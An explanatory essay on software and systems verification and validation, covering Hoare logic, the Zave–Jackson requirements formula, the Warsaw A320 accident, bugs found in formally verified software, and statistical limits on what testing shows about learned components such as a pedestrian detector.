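# Deductive and Inductive Reasoning in Engineering: Verifying and Validating Systems with Learned Components

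## What do verification and validation mean, and how do deduction and induction enter?

Engineers verify and validate a system before people rely on it. Verification checks a system or component against its specification, the written statement of how it must behave. Validation checks that the specification, or the finished system, meets the need behind it. The two are together called "V&V", but a product can pass verification and fail validation. A proof can sometimes settle whether a program meets its specification, while finding out whether the program serves its users ultimately requires observation. This division is less clear for components that learn their behaviour from data, because engineers mostly use learning where nobody can write a full specification.

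The usual way to distinguish verification from validation is with two questions from the software engineer Barry Boehm's *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984). The question for verification is "am I building the product right?" and the question for validation is "am I building the right product?", as worded in GlobalSpec's excerpt from the textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*.

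NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, part of the agency's systems engineering handbook, bases verification on the approved list of "shall" statements and validation on the concept of operations, which describes how people will use the system on its mission. In verification, engineers must show that the product complies with each "shall" statement. Validation takes place under realistic or simulated conditions to find out whether typical users can do their work with the product.

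Engineers use the words "requirement" and "specification" loosely. Here, a requirement is a statement of what people need to be true in the world once the system is in use, and a specification is a statement of how the system or component must behave, precise enough to check behaviour against. By these definitions NASA's "shall" statements are largely specifications, although NASA calls them requirements. Collofello (1988), in *Introduction to Software Verification and Validation*, a teaching module for the Software Engineering Institute, separates the two documents in much the same way, treating the first as an informal statement of the user's needs and the second as a refinement that the product must satisfy. But he defines verification and validation by when they happen. Verification checks, after each phase of development, that the phase's output fulfils what the previous phase laid down,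 and validation evaluates the software at the end. The terminology is still, as he warns students, "often confusing and conflicting".

### A function that is correct and useless

Christian Kästner, who teaches software engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, explains the difference with a function called next_date, which takes a year, month and day and returns the date of the following day in the Gregorian calendar. The tests in his *Quality Assurance Basics*, a chapter of a textbook on software that includes machine learning, check individual dates. The day after 31 January 2011 must be 1 February. The day after 28 February must be the 29th in 2020, which was a leap year, and 1 March in 1900, which was not. One wrong answer for a valid date is a bug, so nobody would accept a next_date that is right for 99 per cent of dates.

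Suppose the function passes every such test, but the customer wanted dates in the Hebrew calendar. The mistake is in the specification, not the code, so the programmers could run next_date on every Gregorian date without finding it. Showing the function to the customer would reveal it.

The same thing happens to much larger systems. NASA's *Product Validation* discusses products that complete verification and then fail a critical phase of validation. It lists consequences ranging from rework and compromises with the customer to cancellation of the project. To avoid this, NASA advises working out early, in frequent conversation with the people concerned, how they will operate the system.

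### Deduction and induction

Deduction is reasoning in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. If the library stays shut on every public holiday, and Monday is a public holiday, then the library will not open on Monday, and nobody needs to walk there to find out. Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. A commuter whose bus has come by ten past eight on every working day since the spring expects it by ten past eight tomorrow. She has good grounds, and more punctual mornings would improve them, but the bus may still break down. (Mathematicians also use the name "induction" for a method of proof. That method is deductive and has no bearing here.)

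Many computer scientists instead define deduction as deriving specific conclusions from general statements, and induction as deriving general statements from specific observations. *A Boxology of Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (van Harmelen and ten Teije, 2019) traces this distinction to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in the late nineteenth century and also states it formally. Let T be a set of general statements, φ a specific statement, and T ⊢ φ mean that φ follows logically from T. Deduction starts from T and derives φ. Induction starts from observations φ₁, …, φₙ and looks for a T such that T ⊢ φᵢ for every one of them.

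Inductive reasoning doesn't have to produce a general law. The commuter reasons from past mornings to one future morning, and her reasoning is still inductive because the conclusion could be false. In terms of the formula, induction gives no guarantee because more than one T can fit the same observations. Suppose someone has seen only calendars for the years 1901 to 2099 and concludes that every fourth year is a leap year. This rule gives the right next day for all of the more than 72,000 dates in that span, but the wrong one for 28 February 1900, which is among Kästner's tests, and for 28 February 2100. The Gregorian rule excludes century years unless they are divisible by 400. A programmer who has that rule as a premise can deduce the answer for 1900 without checking an old calendar.

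### The V-model

Engineers plan their checks along with the design. The V-model is the common diagram of this, and teams in Germany and the United States arrived at it independently in the 1980s. The left arm of the V descends through the stages of design, the code sits at the bottom, and the right arm climbs through the stages of testing. Each design stage has a partner at the same height on the other arm:

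| Design stage | What engineers settle | Matching check |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements analysis | What the system is for and what it must achieve | System testing: run the whole system from end to end |
| Architectural design | Which components there are and how they connect | Integration testing: run several components together |
| Low-level design | How each component works inside | Unit testing: run one small piece, such as next_date, by itself |

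Engineers call it acceptance testing when clients or end users run the system tests themselves. The pairing is useful on the way down as well as on the way up. *Quality Assurance Basics* recommends that when a team identifies a requirement, it also discuss which system test could show that the system meets it. The team can then notice untestable wishes, such as "the display should be intuitive", while they are still easy to reword.

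Validation can start early in development, although the diagram might suggest that verification fills the lower levels and validation comes last, at the top right. That order has some support. The glossary of the Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK), an online reference work, describes validation as building on the results of verification (*Validation (glossary)*), and NASA expects a product to have passed verification before its validation begins. But NASA also wants validation in every phase of development, on models and mock-ups where no product exists yet, because a wrong design costs least to correct at the start. Collofello gives the example of a prototype built to validate a description of requirements. If the programmer who wrote next_date had sketched three sample outputs for the customer on the first day, the Hebrew calendar would have come up before any code existed.

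### Why the two pairs do not line up

Calling verification deductive and validation inductive idealises what engineers do, but it is partly right. A specification can serve as a premise in a proof, and engineers learn what people need by asking and watching them.

Most verification is testing. Engineers run the software on selected inputs and infer by induction from the results how it will behave on the rest. Formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program matches its specification, is expensive and needs specialists. Kästner finds it rare outside a few critical cores, such as those of operating systems and spacecraft control software.

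Validation includes more than trials. NASA's handbook lists the same four methods for validation as for verification: test, analysis, inspection and demonstration. In its validation examples, an inspector checks that a safety pin carries a red flag with the right warning, and a pilot flies tasks in a dimly lit cockpit mock-up to show that the controls are readable. Where there is no prototype to try, engineers use a mathematical model to calculate whether a design will suit its users.

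The question under examination and the kind of reasoning can therefore vary separately, which gives four combinations:

| | Mainly deductive | Mainly inductive |
|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | Proof against a specification: show by mathematics that next_date returns the Gregorian successor of every valid date | Testing against a specification: run next_date on chosen dates and compare the answers |
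| **Validation** | Logical analysis of requirements for consistency: show that no program could satisfy everything the customer has asked for | Trial with users: give next_date to the customer and see whether it does the job |

The lower left cell is the least familiar. Suppose the customer wants a function that returns a date for every input, but also wants it to return an error, and no date, for 30 February. Reasoning alone shows that no program can do both, so the list of wants cannot be a correct account of what the customer needs, and somebody must go back and ask. Collofello lists consistency as one of five objectives of V&V, along with correctness, necessity, sufficiency and performance, but does not assign it to either verification or validation. An engineer could reasonably classify a consistency check as verification when it compares one document with another. Here it counts as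 validation because it checks the list of wants itself.

Deduction can do less in this cell than in the one above it. It can prove that a set of requirements is bad by deriving a contradiction, but consistent requirements can still be wrong for the customer, as the Gregorian specification was. Calculation from a model has a similar limit. The arithmetic can be correct while the model misdescribes the world, and NASA lists poorly formulated equations and incorrect boundary conditions among the reasons validation goes wrong. So a weaker form of the slogan is still true. Where a precise specification exists, verification can sometimes end in a proof relative to that specification, whereas validation at some point requires observing people and the world.

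### Models that come from examples, and a second meaning of "validation"

In supervised learning, engineers obtain a program from examples instead of writing its rules. They collect inputs with the answers they want, such as photographs that people have labelled "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". They choose a general form of function with many adjustable numbers, often millions, and a training procedure changes those numbers step by step to bring the function's outputs closer to the labels. The resulting model can also label new photographs. This is induction by machine, in a looser form than the one van Harmelen and ten Teije give, since a trained model need not reproduce every example it was trained on. Engineers then usually tune the model and test it. To tune it, they compare versions with different settings, such as size or length of training, on a second batch of examples and keep the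 best. They test the finished model on a third batch, the test set, which they have kept out of both training and tuning so that they can estimate how often the model is right.

Machine-learning researchers call the second batch the "validation set". They use it to choose among versions of a model, which is a step in building the model. An engineer who hears that a team has "validated" its model may therefore wrongly suppose that somebody has checked whether it meets the need it was built for, when the team has only finished adjusting the model's settings.

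This confusion is common in published papers. In *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020) read 201 papers on deep learning for diagnosis from medical images that used the word for some step of development. It meant tuning alone in 118 papers (58.7%), testing alone in 74 (36.8%), and both in 9 (4.5%). Two of the papers they quote use the word in different senses. Zhou (2018) divided the cases into 400 for training, 45 for "validation" and 95 for an independent test, while Bien (2018) picked the best model on a "tuning set" and then evaluated it on a "validation set". Usage was equally mixed in medical and non-medical journals.

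Kim and colleagues fear that readers will mistake a tuning result for a test result. Tuning scores tend to be higher, often by a wide margin, than those a model achieves on suitable data from elsewhere. Kim and colleagues did not measure how many readers the word "validation" misleads, and they doubt that anyone could now impose a single usage. They ask, at minimum, that authors define the term early in a paper.

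*CheckList for EvaluAtion of Radiomics research (CLEAR)*, a reporting guideline for studies that extract numerical features from medical images, defines its terms plainly but can still confuse an engineer. It says that researchers tune a model on the validation set and "verify" it on the test set, and neither word has the meaning Boehm gave it.

The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also addresses the clash over the meaning of "validation" in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), its draft, non-binding guidance for makers of medical devices. *FDA issues draft guidance*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, explains that developers often use "validation" for curating data or tuning a model, while the agency uses it to mean confirmation that a product can consistently meet the requirements for its intended use. According to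 the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the FDA tells companies in the draft to keep to the regulatory definition. That definition is close to the one engineers use, and a good score on a test set does not satisfy it by itself. Whether such a score counts as verification or validation is disputed.

### A car that brakes for pedestrians

Hand-written and learned components often work in the same system. In a car with automatic braking, for example, a camera captures images of the road ahead, and a detector outputs whether each image contains pedestrians and where they are. The detector is a learned component, which engineers trained on labelled pictures of streets. Programmers wrote the brake controller by hand. It uses the detector's output and the car's speed to calculate whether to brake and how hard.

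The requirement concerns how the car behaves on the street. The car should not hit people when it could have stopped in time, and it should not brake hard when nobody is in its way, which would startle the driver behind and might lead owners to switch the system off.

Engineers can write a specification for the controller. Part of it might read, "When the detector reports a pedestrian in the car's path, nearer than a stated distance for the present speed, command full braking." Programmers can test the code against that requirement and, because it is precise, can consider proving that the code meets it. Engineers have no equally precise requirement for the detector. "Report a pedestrian whenever there is one in view" states what everybody wants, but it describes people on a road, while the detector receives a grid of brightness and colour values. Nobody knows how to write a rule that sorts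 every possible grid correctly, which is why the engineers trained the detector on examples.

Suppose a man with an umbrella steps off the kerb at dusk and the detector misses him. The controller receives no report of a pedestrian, so it does not brake, as its specification allows, and the car hits him. The car could also hit him when both components work correctly, if the detector reports him and the controller commands full braking but the car slides on ice. In that case, a domain assumption was false. A domain assumption is a claim about the world outside the system that must be true for the system to meet its requirement, and here it was that the tyres grip the road.

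## What does a proof about a program establish?

A proof that the brake controller meets its specification is a mathematical argument about the text of a program. It can cover every possible input at once, which no number of test runs can do. But it shows only that the program meets the specification, and it relies on premises about the machine and the road that mathematics cannot establish. Such a proof would not have saved the man with the umbrella, whether the detector missed him or the car slid on ice.

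### Preconditions and postconditions

The usual form for such a theorem comes from the British computer scientist Tony Hoare. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) introduced a notation that programmers now write as {P} C {Q} and call a Hoare triple. C is a program or a piece of one. The precondition P is a statement about the program's variables before C runs, and the postcondition Q is a statement about them afterwards. The triple means that if P is true when C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true when it finishes.

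Take the last step of the brake controller. Earlier code has worked out how hard to brake and stored the answer under the name "request". The brakes accept only numbers from 0 (released) to 1 (full braking), but the earlier arithmetic might produce 1.3 or −0.2. Three lines bring the number into range:

```
command := request
command := max(0, command)
command := min(1, command)
```

The sign := stores the value on its right under the name on its left, max picks the larger of two numbers, and min picks the smaller. The triple to prove has the precondition "true" and the postcondition 0 ≤ command ≤ 1. The precondition "true" always holds, so the theorem has to hold for any number given as the request.

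Hoare's rule for assignments works backwards. Whatever must be true of a variable after the assignment must already be true, before it, of the expression on the right. To find what a line needs, take the statement that should hold after it and put the right-hand side in place of the variable. Starting from the bottom:

1. The third line must leave 0 ≤ command ≤ 1. Substitution gives 0 ≤ min(1, command) ≤ 1. The smaller of 1 and anything is at most 1, and it is at least 0 whenever command is. All the third line needs beforehand, then, is 0 ≤ command.
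2. The second line must leave 0 ≤ command. Substitution gives 0 ≤ max(0, command), which is true of every number.
3. The first line must leave that same statement true. Substitution gives 0 ≤ max(0, request), which is true whatever the request is.

Two more of Hoare's rules complete the proof. The rule of composition joins two lines when the first line's postcondition is the second line's precondition. The rule of consequence allows a stronger precondition or a weaker postcondition, which is why step 1 could use 0 ≤ command in place of the longer formula. If the computer stores the request in 64 bits, the request has about 18 quintillion possible values, and trying them all at a billion per second would take more than 580 years.

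This result is weaker than it may seem, because the one-line program "command := 0" satisfies the same precondition and postcondition, and a car with that controller never brakes. The programmer can exclude that program by strengthening the postcondition to require that the command equal the request whenever the request is already between 0 and 1. The three lines satisfy this postcondition too, since neither max nor min changes a number that is already in range. But somebody has to notice that the first postcondition was too weak, since the proof does not show this.

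### Programs that never finish

Hoare's example is a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0. While y ≤ r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. With x = 17 and y = 5, r goes through 17, 12, 7 and 2, and q ends at 3.

The number of times the loop will run isn't known in advance, so the proof needs an invariant, a statement that remains true after each pass. Here the invariant is x = r + y × q. It holds at the start, when r = x and q = 0. Each pass replaces r with r − y and q with q + 1, which keeps the equation true because (r − y) + y × (q + 1) = r + y × q. The equation therefore holds after any number of passes. The loop stops only when r is smaller than y, and then q is the quotient and r is the remainder.

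The precondition of this theorem is also "true", which lets y be 0. In that case the program keeps subtracting 0 from r and never stops. The theorem is still correct, since a triple concerns only runs that finish. Hoare acknowledges as a deficiency that his rules give no basis for proving that a program terminates. A brake controller stuck in an endless loop would satisfy any triple written for it. Engineers have to prove separately that a program finishes, and for brakes they also have to show that it finishes in time.

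The 1969 rules covered a very small language. Apt and Olderog (2019) trace the method's growth over fifty years, from Hoare's own extensions in 1971 to separation logic, which deals with programs that share and rearrange memory.

Even for three lines of arithmetic, a proof depends on how the machine represents numbers. The proof above used the real numbers of mathematics, and Hoare lists real arithmetic among the things his rules left out. Computers approximate real numbers, and most also store a special value, "not a number" or NaN, for results such as zero divided by zero. Any test of whether NaN is smaller than, larger than or equal to a number comes out false. In Python, max(0, NaN) gives 0 but max(NaN, 0) gives NaN. The order makes no difference in ordinary mathematics, so the proof also works for a version of the program with the arguments swapped in the second and third lines. In that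 version, a NaN request passes through to the brakes. The proof is still valid, but one of its premises, that the request is a real number, is false.

Proofs about whole-number arithmetic can also depend on the machine. Hoare considers a toy computer whose largest number is 3. When it adds 1 to 3, the program might halt, or the answer might stay at 3 or wrap round to 0. His basic axioms for non-negative whole numbers hold in all three cases, so a proof from those axioms alone does too. A proof that also assumes wrap-round holds only on machines that wrap round, and Hoare wants programmers to state that assumption as a condition of using the program.

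### From the program to the road

The postcondition concerns a number in a computer's memory, and the requirement concerns a person on a street. The standard account of how to get from one to the other is *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. It relates three kinds of statement in one formula:

D, S ⊢ R

D stands for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The formula states that R follows logically from D and S, so if the machine behaves as S describes and the world is as D describes, R is met. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary that draws on the 1997 paper, distinguishes these statements by grammatical mood. Domain assumptions are in the indicative because they describe how the world is regardless of the machine, while requirements and specifications are in the optative, the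 mood of wishes. Zave, in her own account of the work, calls the environment the only thing that matters for requirements.

Jackson's *The meaning of requirements* (1997) writes E instead of D for the environment and puts two conditions on the formula. One is that S may mention only events and states that the machine shares with its environment. A lift controller can switch on a motor and read a sensor in the shaft, but it cannot detect which passenger has just walked out. If the building's owner wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request once that passenger leaves, no program can do this with ordinary lift equipment. Similarly, no brake controller can stop for a child whom a parked van hides from the camera.

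The other condition is that R must follow from D and S "with no further knowledge of the environment". If the argument works only when drivers slow down near schools, the claim that they do belongs in D, where others can read it and disagree.

For the braking car, D might consist of five claims:

- The car is travelling at no more than 15 metres per second (54 km/h).
- The detector reports any pedestrian in the car's path from a distance of at least 30 m.
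- The brakes take full hold no more than 0.5 seconds after the controller receives the report.
- Under full braking the car loses at least 6 metres per second of speed every second, or 6 m/s².
- The pedestrian does not move towards the car.

S requires the controller to command full braking when the detector reports a pedestrian in the car's path no more than 30 m away, and to maintain it until the car stops. R requires the car to stop before it reaches the pedestrian.

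The deduction uses only school physics. In the half second before the brakes take hold, the car covers at most 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 m. A car braking at a constant rate a from speed v travels v²/2a before it stops, which here is 225/12 = 18.75 m. The car therefore stops within 26.25 m, with at least 3.75 m to spare.

Now let it rain, so that the tyres grip only half as well:

| | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
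| Deceleration under full braking | 6 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| Distance before the brakes take hold | 7.5 m | 7.5 m |
| Distance under braking | 18.75 m | 37.5 m |
| Total | 26.25 m | 45 m |

The car reaches the pedestrian at about 9.5 m/s (34 km/h), even though the detector works and the controller does exactly what S requires. The deduction is still valid, because it shows only what happens if the car can brake at 6 m/s², and the car can't brake that hard on the wet road.

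Any deceleration above 5 m/s² would be enough, so the engineers required more grip than they needed. At 3 m/s², a car travelling at 12 m/s needs 6 m before the brakes take hold and 24 m after, or 30 m in all. The engineers could therefore add to S a requirement that the car stay below 12 m/s on a wet road. The controller would then have to detect a wet road, perhaps with a rain sensor, and D would need a new claim that the sensor reports rain whenever the road is slippery. That claim would fail less often than the original assumption, but it would still be false on a clear morning with black ice.

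Jackson adds that D has to describe the world as it will be once the machine is in use, and he warns that human habits and traffic are notoriously hard to predict. Drivers who get used to automatic braking might look at the road less, so assumptions that were true of them before they bought the car might become false.

Berry, in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, calls D, S ⊢ R the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula". He treats whether code meets S as a question of logic, but the truth of the whole formula as an empirical question, because D and R are about the real world. It seems more exact to call only D empirical, because the step from D and S to R is a deduction, which remained valid in the rain. Berry's practical point still holds, since nobody can tell from the formula whether the car will stop. The clearest example is the second claim on the list, that the learned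 detector reports every pedestrian from 30 m. The detector is part of the controller's environment, and the engineers can support the claim only by testing the detector.

### Warsaw, 14 September 1993

A Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. According to O'Reilly's *Reliability requirements*, a section of a software engineering textbook, the software that controlled the plane's braking had operated as specified.

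An airliner slows down on a runway using wheel brakes, spoilers and reverse thrust. Spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and reduce lift, which puts more of the aircraft's weight on the wheels. Reverse thrust redirects the engines' airflow forwards. As with the car, the requirement has two parts. Spoilers and reverse thrust should be available as soon as the aircraft is on the ground, and they must not come on in the air, where reverse thrust would be catastrophic.

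A computer cannot directly observe that an aircraft has landed. The *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) describes the two signs of landing that the A320's designers used, weight on the landing gear and wheel speed. Each of the two main landing gear legs has a shock absorber that compresses under a load of at least 6,300 kg. Reverse thrust was available only when both shock absorbers had compressed. The spoilers could deploy either under that condition or when the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots. The crew could not override either rule.

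Other pilots had warned of windshear, a sudden change of wind, so the crew came in about 20 knots faster than usual, as their airline's manual allowed. They also had a tailwind well above the limit of 10 knots. The pilot banked the aircraft to the right to counter a crosswind, so the right landing gear touched down first, 770 m along the 2,800 m runway. The left landing gear came down firmly nine seconds later, at 1,525 m. The spoilers and reverse thrust started to deploy only then, and the wheel brakes started working about four seconds after that. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

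For reverse thrust, the domain assumption was that both shock absorbers are compressed if and only if the aircraft is on the ground. They were never both compressed in flight, and no thrust reverser opened in the air. But the assumption failed during the landing, when the aircraft was on the ground for nine seconds without both shock absorbers compressed.

It could have been false even in a level landing. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimates that at 152 knots the wings were still carrying 51.5 of the aircraft's roughly 59 tonnes. That left 7.3 tonnes on the wheels, less than the 12.6 tonnes that two shock absorbers need between them. He estimates that braking would still have started about four seconds late with the wings level.

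Leyman, who once ran landing-gear engineering for the A320 at British Aerospace, also calculated where the aircraft would have stopped under other conditions. With no delay in braking and everything else unchanged, it would have stopped 2,745 m from the start of the runway, 85 m short of the 2,830 m he takes as available, though he had to guess some of the aerodynamic figures in his model. Had the crew kept to the speed and tailwind limits in the airline's manual, the shock absorbers would have compressed on landing and the aircraft would have stopped in 2,225 m. He concludes that crew, design and weather were all causes and that singling one out is not useful. The Main Commission put the crew's decisions first and said the braking design had limited what they could do. It asked the manufacturer to look into an emergency override.

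The example is now common in teaching. *Gathering Requirements*, a set of Carnegie Mellon University slides by Eunsuk Kang and Christian Kästner, says the designers assumed that wheels turn whenever the aircraft is on the ground, which is false when tyres slide on a film of water. This is a simplification, because wheel speed could release the spoilers but, according to the official account, not reverse thrust. The slides also cite a 2007 investigation by the US National Research Council, which attributed only 3% of fatal software accidents to bugs in code and most of the rest to badly understood requirements or poor usability. If that is roughly right, proofs that code meets its specification could have prevented few of those accidents. However, the percentage depends on how one classifies accidents with several causes, and the Warsaw accident is hard to classify.

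The phrase "on the ground" is also imprecise. For nine seconds the aircraft had its right wheels on the runway, and for most of that time its nose wheel too. Whether it had landed depends on what "landed" means. Jackson raises a similar question about airline schedules, asking whether a cancelled flight is a flight. He advises building requirements only from terms whose instances people can recognise reliably. The A320's designers had such a term in the state of a switch on a shock absorber. The pilots wanted something vaguer, which did not match the state of the switch on that wet evening.

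### What testers found in proved software

Programmers prove things about source code, which a compiler then translates into the machine instructions that the processor runs. A mistake in the translation can make a correct program behave incorrectly. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) looked for such mistakes with Csmith, a tool they built to generate random C programs. If two compilers translate the same valid program into code that prints different answers, at least one of them is wrong. Over three years, the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and produced wrong code for others without warning.

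One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had produced a machine-checked proof that its compiled code behaves as the source program prescribes. A compiler has a front end, which reads the source, a middle end, which rearranges the program to make it faster, and a back end, which writes out the instructions. *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), a post on computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, quotes Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the middle-end bugs they had found in all the other compilers were absent from CompCert. By early 2011 its development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time. CompCert's earlier errors must therefore have come from its front or back end, and the proof did not then cover the whole front end.

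Csmith later found another kind of bug. In a comment on *Trust, But Verify*, a post by Regehr, one of Csmith's makers, someone who evidently works on CompCert recalls adding support for a larger integer type. Csmith found cases the developers had forgotten, in which the back end stopped with an internal error. This does not contradict the proof, because CompCert's theorem covers only the code that the compiler produces. Even a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem. This is the same gap as with Hoare's division by zero.

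Proved systems that work over a network depend on more outside components. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each, several computers cooperate by sending messages, and the developers had proved that they do so correctly. By reading and testing the code, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs, many of them serious. Some crashed servers and others caused wrong results.

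Jones (2017) and Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a thread on a mailing list about system safety, quote the paper on where the bugs lay. They occurred where the proved components met something else, in three places:

- The specification. The lecture notes MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems* point out that a specification can promise too little or too much, for instance about whether a request takes effect at most once.
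- The shim layer, the unproved code that connects the proved part to the operating system and the network. It is here that assumptions about how packets and files behave come in.
- The auxiliary tools, the software around the proof. If the tool that checks a proof has a bug, or somebody runs it wrongly, a failed proof can pass for a good one.

None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, which the developers had set out to prove correct. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and searched specifically for protocol bugs. Three research systems are a small sample, and a search that finds nothing is only inductive evidence. But the finding agrees with the CompCert result, and in both studies the researchers had a strong incentive to find a bug in the proved part.

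Proving a design correct is different from proving code correct, and accounts of "verified" software often blur the two. Raft is a protocol that lets a group of computers agree on one sequence of events. It has a formal specification, but many programmers have implemented it by hand without proving their code correct. In *finding bugs in raft implementations*, Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, reports bugs in such unproved implementations and notes that the formal specification covers only the core of the protocol.

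### The dispute over proof

Long before CompCert, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that proofs about programs could not deliver what their supporters hoped for. Mathematicians, they argued, believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, find mistakes, simplify it and use the result in their own work, not because somebody has written down a chain of formal steps. They thought proofs about programs were too long, shallow and dull for anyone to do this. They doubted that a programmer who left a verifier running and came back to an enormous printout and the word "VERIFIED" would have learned much. They also thought that the specification of any real system would be as long and as changeable as the program, and so no easier to trust.

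One reply is that people don't need to read a proof of this kind. A small program can check every step, leaving people to examine the checker and the statement of the theorem. CompCert is good evidence for this reply, because it is a usable compiler whose proof is far too long for casual reading, and the part covered by the proof withstood testing with Csmith. The critics' argument about specifications has lasted better. No machine can check that a specification describes what people want, and some of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in specifications. The critics were also right for decades about the effort required, since proofs of whole programs remain rare, though machines have now begun to write proofs as well as check them.

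The philosopher James Fetzer raised a more radical objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that supporters of verification were using the word "program" in two senses. It can mean an algorithm, which is an abstract structure that people can prove things about, or it can mean a physical process running on a computer. What the physical process will do depends on causes such as voltages, temperature and the state of the wiring, and people learn about causes from experience. A proof about how a machine will perform would therefore need premises about that machine, and no proof could make those premises certain. Fetzer concluded that performance could not be guaranteed, even in theory.

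Many computer scientists were furious with Fetzer, and some protested to the journal that he had refuted a claim nobody made. Hoare had at least come close to making it. In the first sentence of his 1969 paper, he calls programming an exact science, in which one can in principle deduce "all the consequences of executing it in any given environment" from the program's text. Later in the paper he is more careful and acknowledges the limit Fetzer would point to. He writes that once people have proved the program, the compiler and the hardware design correct, the only limit on their confidence will be the reliability of the electronics.

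The better replies accepted his distinction but denied that it was fatal. The logician Jon Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), treated the quarrel as an old one about applied mathematics. A proof concerns a mathematical model of the computer, and it is a mistake to confuse the model with the computer itself. Engineers who calculate the load on a bridge also work with a model, and nobody considers their calculations pointless. Avra Cohn, who had worked on proofs about the Viper microprocessor, made much the same point in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989). Her proofs related descriptions of the chip to one another, and neither the chip itself nor its designers' intentions could appear in a proof.

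After these replies, Fetzer's argument still holds as a claim about certainty. But it does not show that the physical premises are seriously doubtful, and for some machines they are not. Jackson explained why in a 1997 paper that was not a reply to Fetzer. Manufacturers build a computer to fit its formal description, so a programmer who reads in the manual that an instruction copies one register to another can rely on it for practical purposes. Likewise, engineers design a keyboard's circuit so that there is no doubt whether someone has pressed a key. It can be much less clear whether one car has hit another in a traffic incident, because nobody designed the street to match a description.

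The premises of one proof can therefore deserve very different amounts of trust. For the braking car, the proof that the command stays between 0 and 1 needs a processor that compares numbers correctly, and manufacturers have made and tested such processors in enormous numbers. The proof that the car stops in time needs the tyres to provide a deceleration of 6 m/s², which an engineer can measure on a test track but which rain can reduce. It also needs a detector that reports every pedestrian from 30 m. The only evidence for that premise is the detector's record on the pictures people have shown it, since no manual or law of physics supports it.

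## How much can testing show?

A test record can show that a detector probably fails less often than some stated rate, but not that it never fails. How low a rate the record supports depends on the number of tests and on how closely they resemble use. A system's operational profile is the distribution of inputs and conditions it meets in use. For the braking car, the profile includes how often people step off the kerb at noon or at dusk, in sun or in rain, in full view or from behind a parked van. Engineers who draw their tests at random from this profile can estimate the detector's failure rate in use, much as a pollster can estimate a country's vote from a random sample of a few thousand voters.

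### From a clean record to a bound

Suppose the detector passes an encounter if it reports the pedestrian from at least 30 m away, and any other result is a miss. Let p be the probability of a miss in a randomly drawn encounter. The detector passes one encounter with probability 1 − p, and n independent encounters in a row with probability (1 − p)^n.

The engineers don't know p, but after n passes they can reject the values of p that would have made such a run unlikely. At 95% confidence, they reject every value that gives a clean run less than a 5% chance. The largest value left satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so the bound is

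p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

After 30,000 encounters without a miss, the 95% confidence bound on the miss rate is 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. The 95% means that if the true rate were worse than 1 in 10,000, fewer than one in twenty such series of tests would finish without a miss. The probability that this particular detector is within the bound also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe about it beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

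The true rate may be far lower than the bound, but a single miss among the 30,000 encounters would raise the bound to about 4.74/30,000, or 1 in 6,300. Even 1 in 10,000 may be too many. If 10,000 cars each meet ten pedestrians a day, a detector with that miss rate would miss about ten people a day. The argument about stopping distances also depends on the detector reporting every pedestrian from 30 m. No number of tests can establish that, because the bound of 3/n never reaches zero.

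Most learned models make some mistakes on their test set, so engineers report an accuracy with a confidence interval. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 examples right. The standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or about 0.0069, and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 93.6% to 96.4%. The engineers would need 4,000 examples to halve the interval's width.

Kästner's lecture slides *Model Quality* pass on the rule of thumb that thousands of examples are usually enough and tens of thousands are probably overkill. That is sensible for measuring an accuracy of 95%, because mistakes are common enough to count. But to show that a detector misses no more than one pedestrian in a million, engineers would need 3 million encounters without a miss.

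### One failure in a billion hours

For the most critical systems, the required reliability is too high to show by testing. According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, the requirement engineers quote most often is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation for a civil airliner, although this requirement excludes software faults. They don't consider it excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over thirty years, and the system is likely to be one of many on board.

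By the 3/n formula, engineers need 3 billion failure-free hours to support this claim. One computer running day and night would take about 342,000 years, and 10,000 computers would take about 34 years.

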